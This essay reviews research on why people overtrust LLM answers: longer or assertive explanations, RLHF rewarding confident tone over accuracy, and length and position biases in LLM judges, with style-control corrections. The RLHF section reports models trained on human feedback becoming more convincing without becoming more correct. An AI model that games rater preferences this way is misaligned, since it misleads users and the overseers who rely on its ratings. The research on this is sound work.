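A longer explanation can make an answer more convincing even if the answer stays the same. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the chance that an answer from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o was right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence, even though each model chose its answer before writing the explanation and the extra length could not improve the answer.

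People also tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers that came with the models' default explanations. The questions may have exaggerated this, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who trusts a chatbot because it is usually reliable would have looked overconfident on these questions.

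In the second part of the study, the explanations opened with wording expressing low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, people gave better calibrated estimates and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability that their normal wording did not convey.

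More evidence does not always help people recognize their own mistakes. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had people check claims using retrieved passages, a model's explanations, or both. With this help, people's average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 whether they were right or wrong. Without help, it was low in both cases. People who took longer were not noticeably more accurate, so time spent is a poor measure of how well people check.

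### What happens when models learn from these ratings

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This can make any trait that raises the scores more common, even if it doesn't improve the answers.

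Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed to some people and how highly others rated it. In a separate set of 900 answers, refusals lowered the overall score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Training a model on such scores rewards it for answering everything and sounding certain. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about tests that reward guessing, but here the reward comes from people's preferences.

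Raters could reward a change of tone much more than a real reduction in errors. They reported errors in 2.2% of authoritative answers when 24.6% had one, or about one report for every eleven faulty answers. At that rate, an authoritative model would have to be wrong in about 79% of its answers before raters reported errors as often as they did for the uncertain ones (7.1%). This assumes that raters would keep missing errors at the same rate, which is unlikely if a model is usually wrong.

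There is some evidence that training has this effect. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary because the models differ in many other ways, and Command was also trained on human preference scores, though by a different method. A proper test would start with two copies of the same model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported more direct evidence in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), where training on human feedback made models more convincing without making them more correct.

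In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's output picked up its style but not its factual accuracy. Norman and colleagues claim more broadly that tests of perceived coherence and helpfulness led developers to build models that invented references and links. They give no measurements to support this claim, so it is plausible but unproven.

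Command's largest model received similar quality ratings with less assertive answers, so developers have some room to improve writing quality or accuracy without sacrificing the other.

### Automatic judges and how to correct them

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to compare answers, because models are cheaper and faster. In Wu and Aji's study, all the judges favoured longer answers, GPT-4 most of all, and both models favoured whichever answer came first. GPT-4 also penalized bad grammar far more heavily than people did. These models are now old, so the biases may differ in size in current ones, but anyone can repeat the test by changing one feature of an answer at a time.

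The bias towards the first answer is the easiest to deal with, since researchers can show each pair in both orders. Length requires a statistical correction. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of comparisons, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and its answers are 200 words longer. If each extra 100 words multiplies the odds of winning by 1.2 in the data for all models, length accounts for a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. Dividing 1.5 by 1.44 leaves odds of about 1.04, so A would win about 51% of comparisons at equal length. Public chatbot rankings apply this kind of correction, called style control, to length and to formatting such as headings and lists.

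Style control can remove the unfair advantage an answer gets from features such as length, but it can't correct for false claims that the judge missed. It may also overcorrect when the extra words contain useful information.

Wu and Aji found that GPT-4 judged considerably better when asked separately about accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, it rated the ungrammatical correct answers at 1018 and the answers with major errors at 794, reversing its earlier preference. But it rated the well-written correct answers at 1200, so bad grammar still lowered the accuracy scores of correct answers. Separate questions did not help the crowd, who rated short correct answers at 963 for accuracy and short answers with major errors at 955.

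A judge also needs something to check the answer against. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT overrated its own biographies much less when it had Wikipedia passages. Supplying evidence may also reduce the bias towards length. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), models that answered questions from supplied passages showed no significant preference for long ones, favouring those of more than 300 words in 40% to 55.5% of cases, depending on the model and question set. All the passages contained the true answer, so the test does not show whether models would prefer a long false passage to a short true one.

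### When readers do notice

Repetition misleads readers less when they judge a statement's truth as they first read it. In the studies Ye and colleagues reviewed, repetition raised judged truth by only 0.10 standard deviations in that case, compared with 0.42 when people did an unrelated task first. Specific signs that a statement was false, such as an unreliable source or a correction, reversed the effect on average. General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference. A permanent notice under a chat window that the model can make mistakes may therefore do little, though a warning about a particular claim could do more.

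Hosking and colleagues found that people who had just gone through a list of possible errors in model output gave overall scores that depended more on those errors than the scores of people who hadn't. Expressions of uncertainty also seem to help, since raters came closest to the researchers' error count when the answers sounded unsure.

It is less certain that broken text makes people check more carefully. To test raters' attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different question. The raters rightly marked it as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, even though changing the question does not change whether an answer's facts are right. They seem to have formed a bad impression of the whole answer and marked it down on everything.

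Suspicion of garbled text is useful only if it falls mainly on false claims. Suppose readers reject 30% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones in a clean text, but 50% and 30% in a garbled one. They catch more errors in the garbled text, but only because their rejection rate rises by 20 percentage points for true and false claims alike. An experiment on garbled text would have to measure both rates and record whether people looked anything up.

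Readers may also fail to notice broken text. Wu and Aji's crowd raters gave ungrammatical answers only slightly lower marks for language than correct ones. In Hosking and colleagues' study, raters reported repetition in 1.2% of authoritative answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. For answers in complex language, the figures were 3.2% and 15.2%. These percentages come from only a handful of repetitive answers, which may not have included any endless loops, and those would be much harder to miss. Still, an impressive style may keep readers from noticing mild incoherence as well as false statements.
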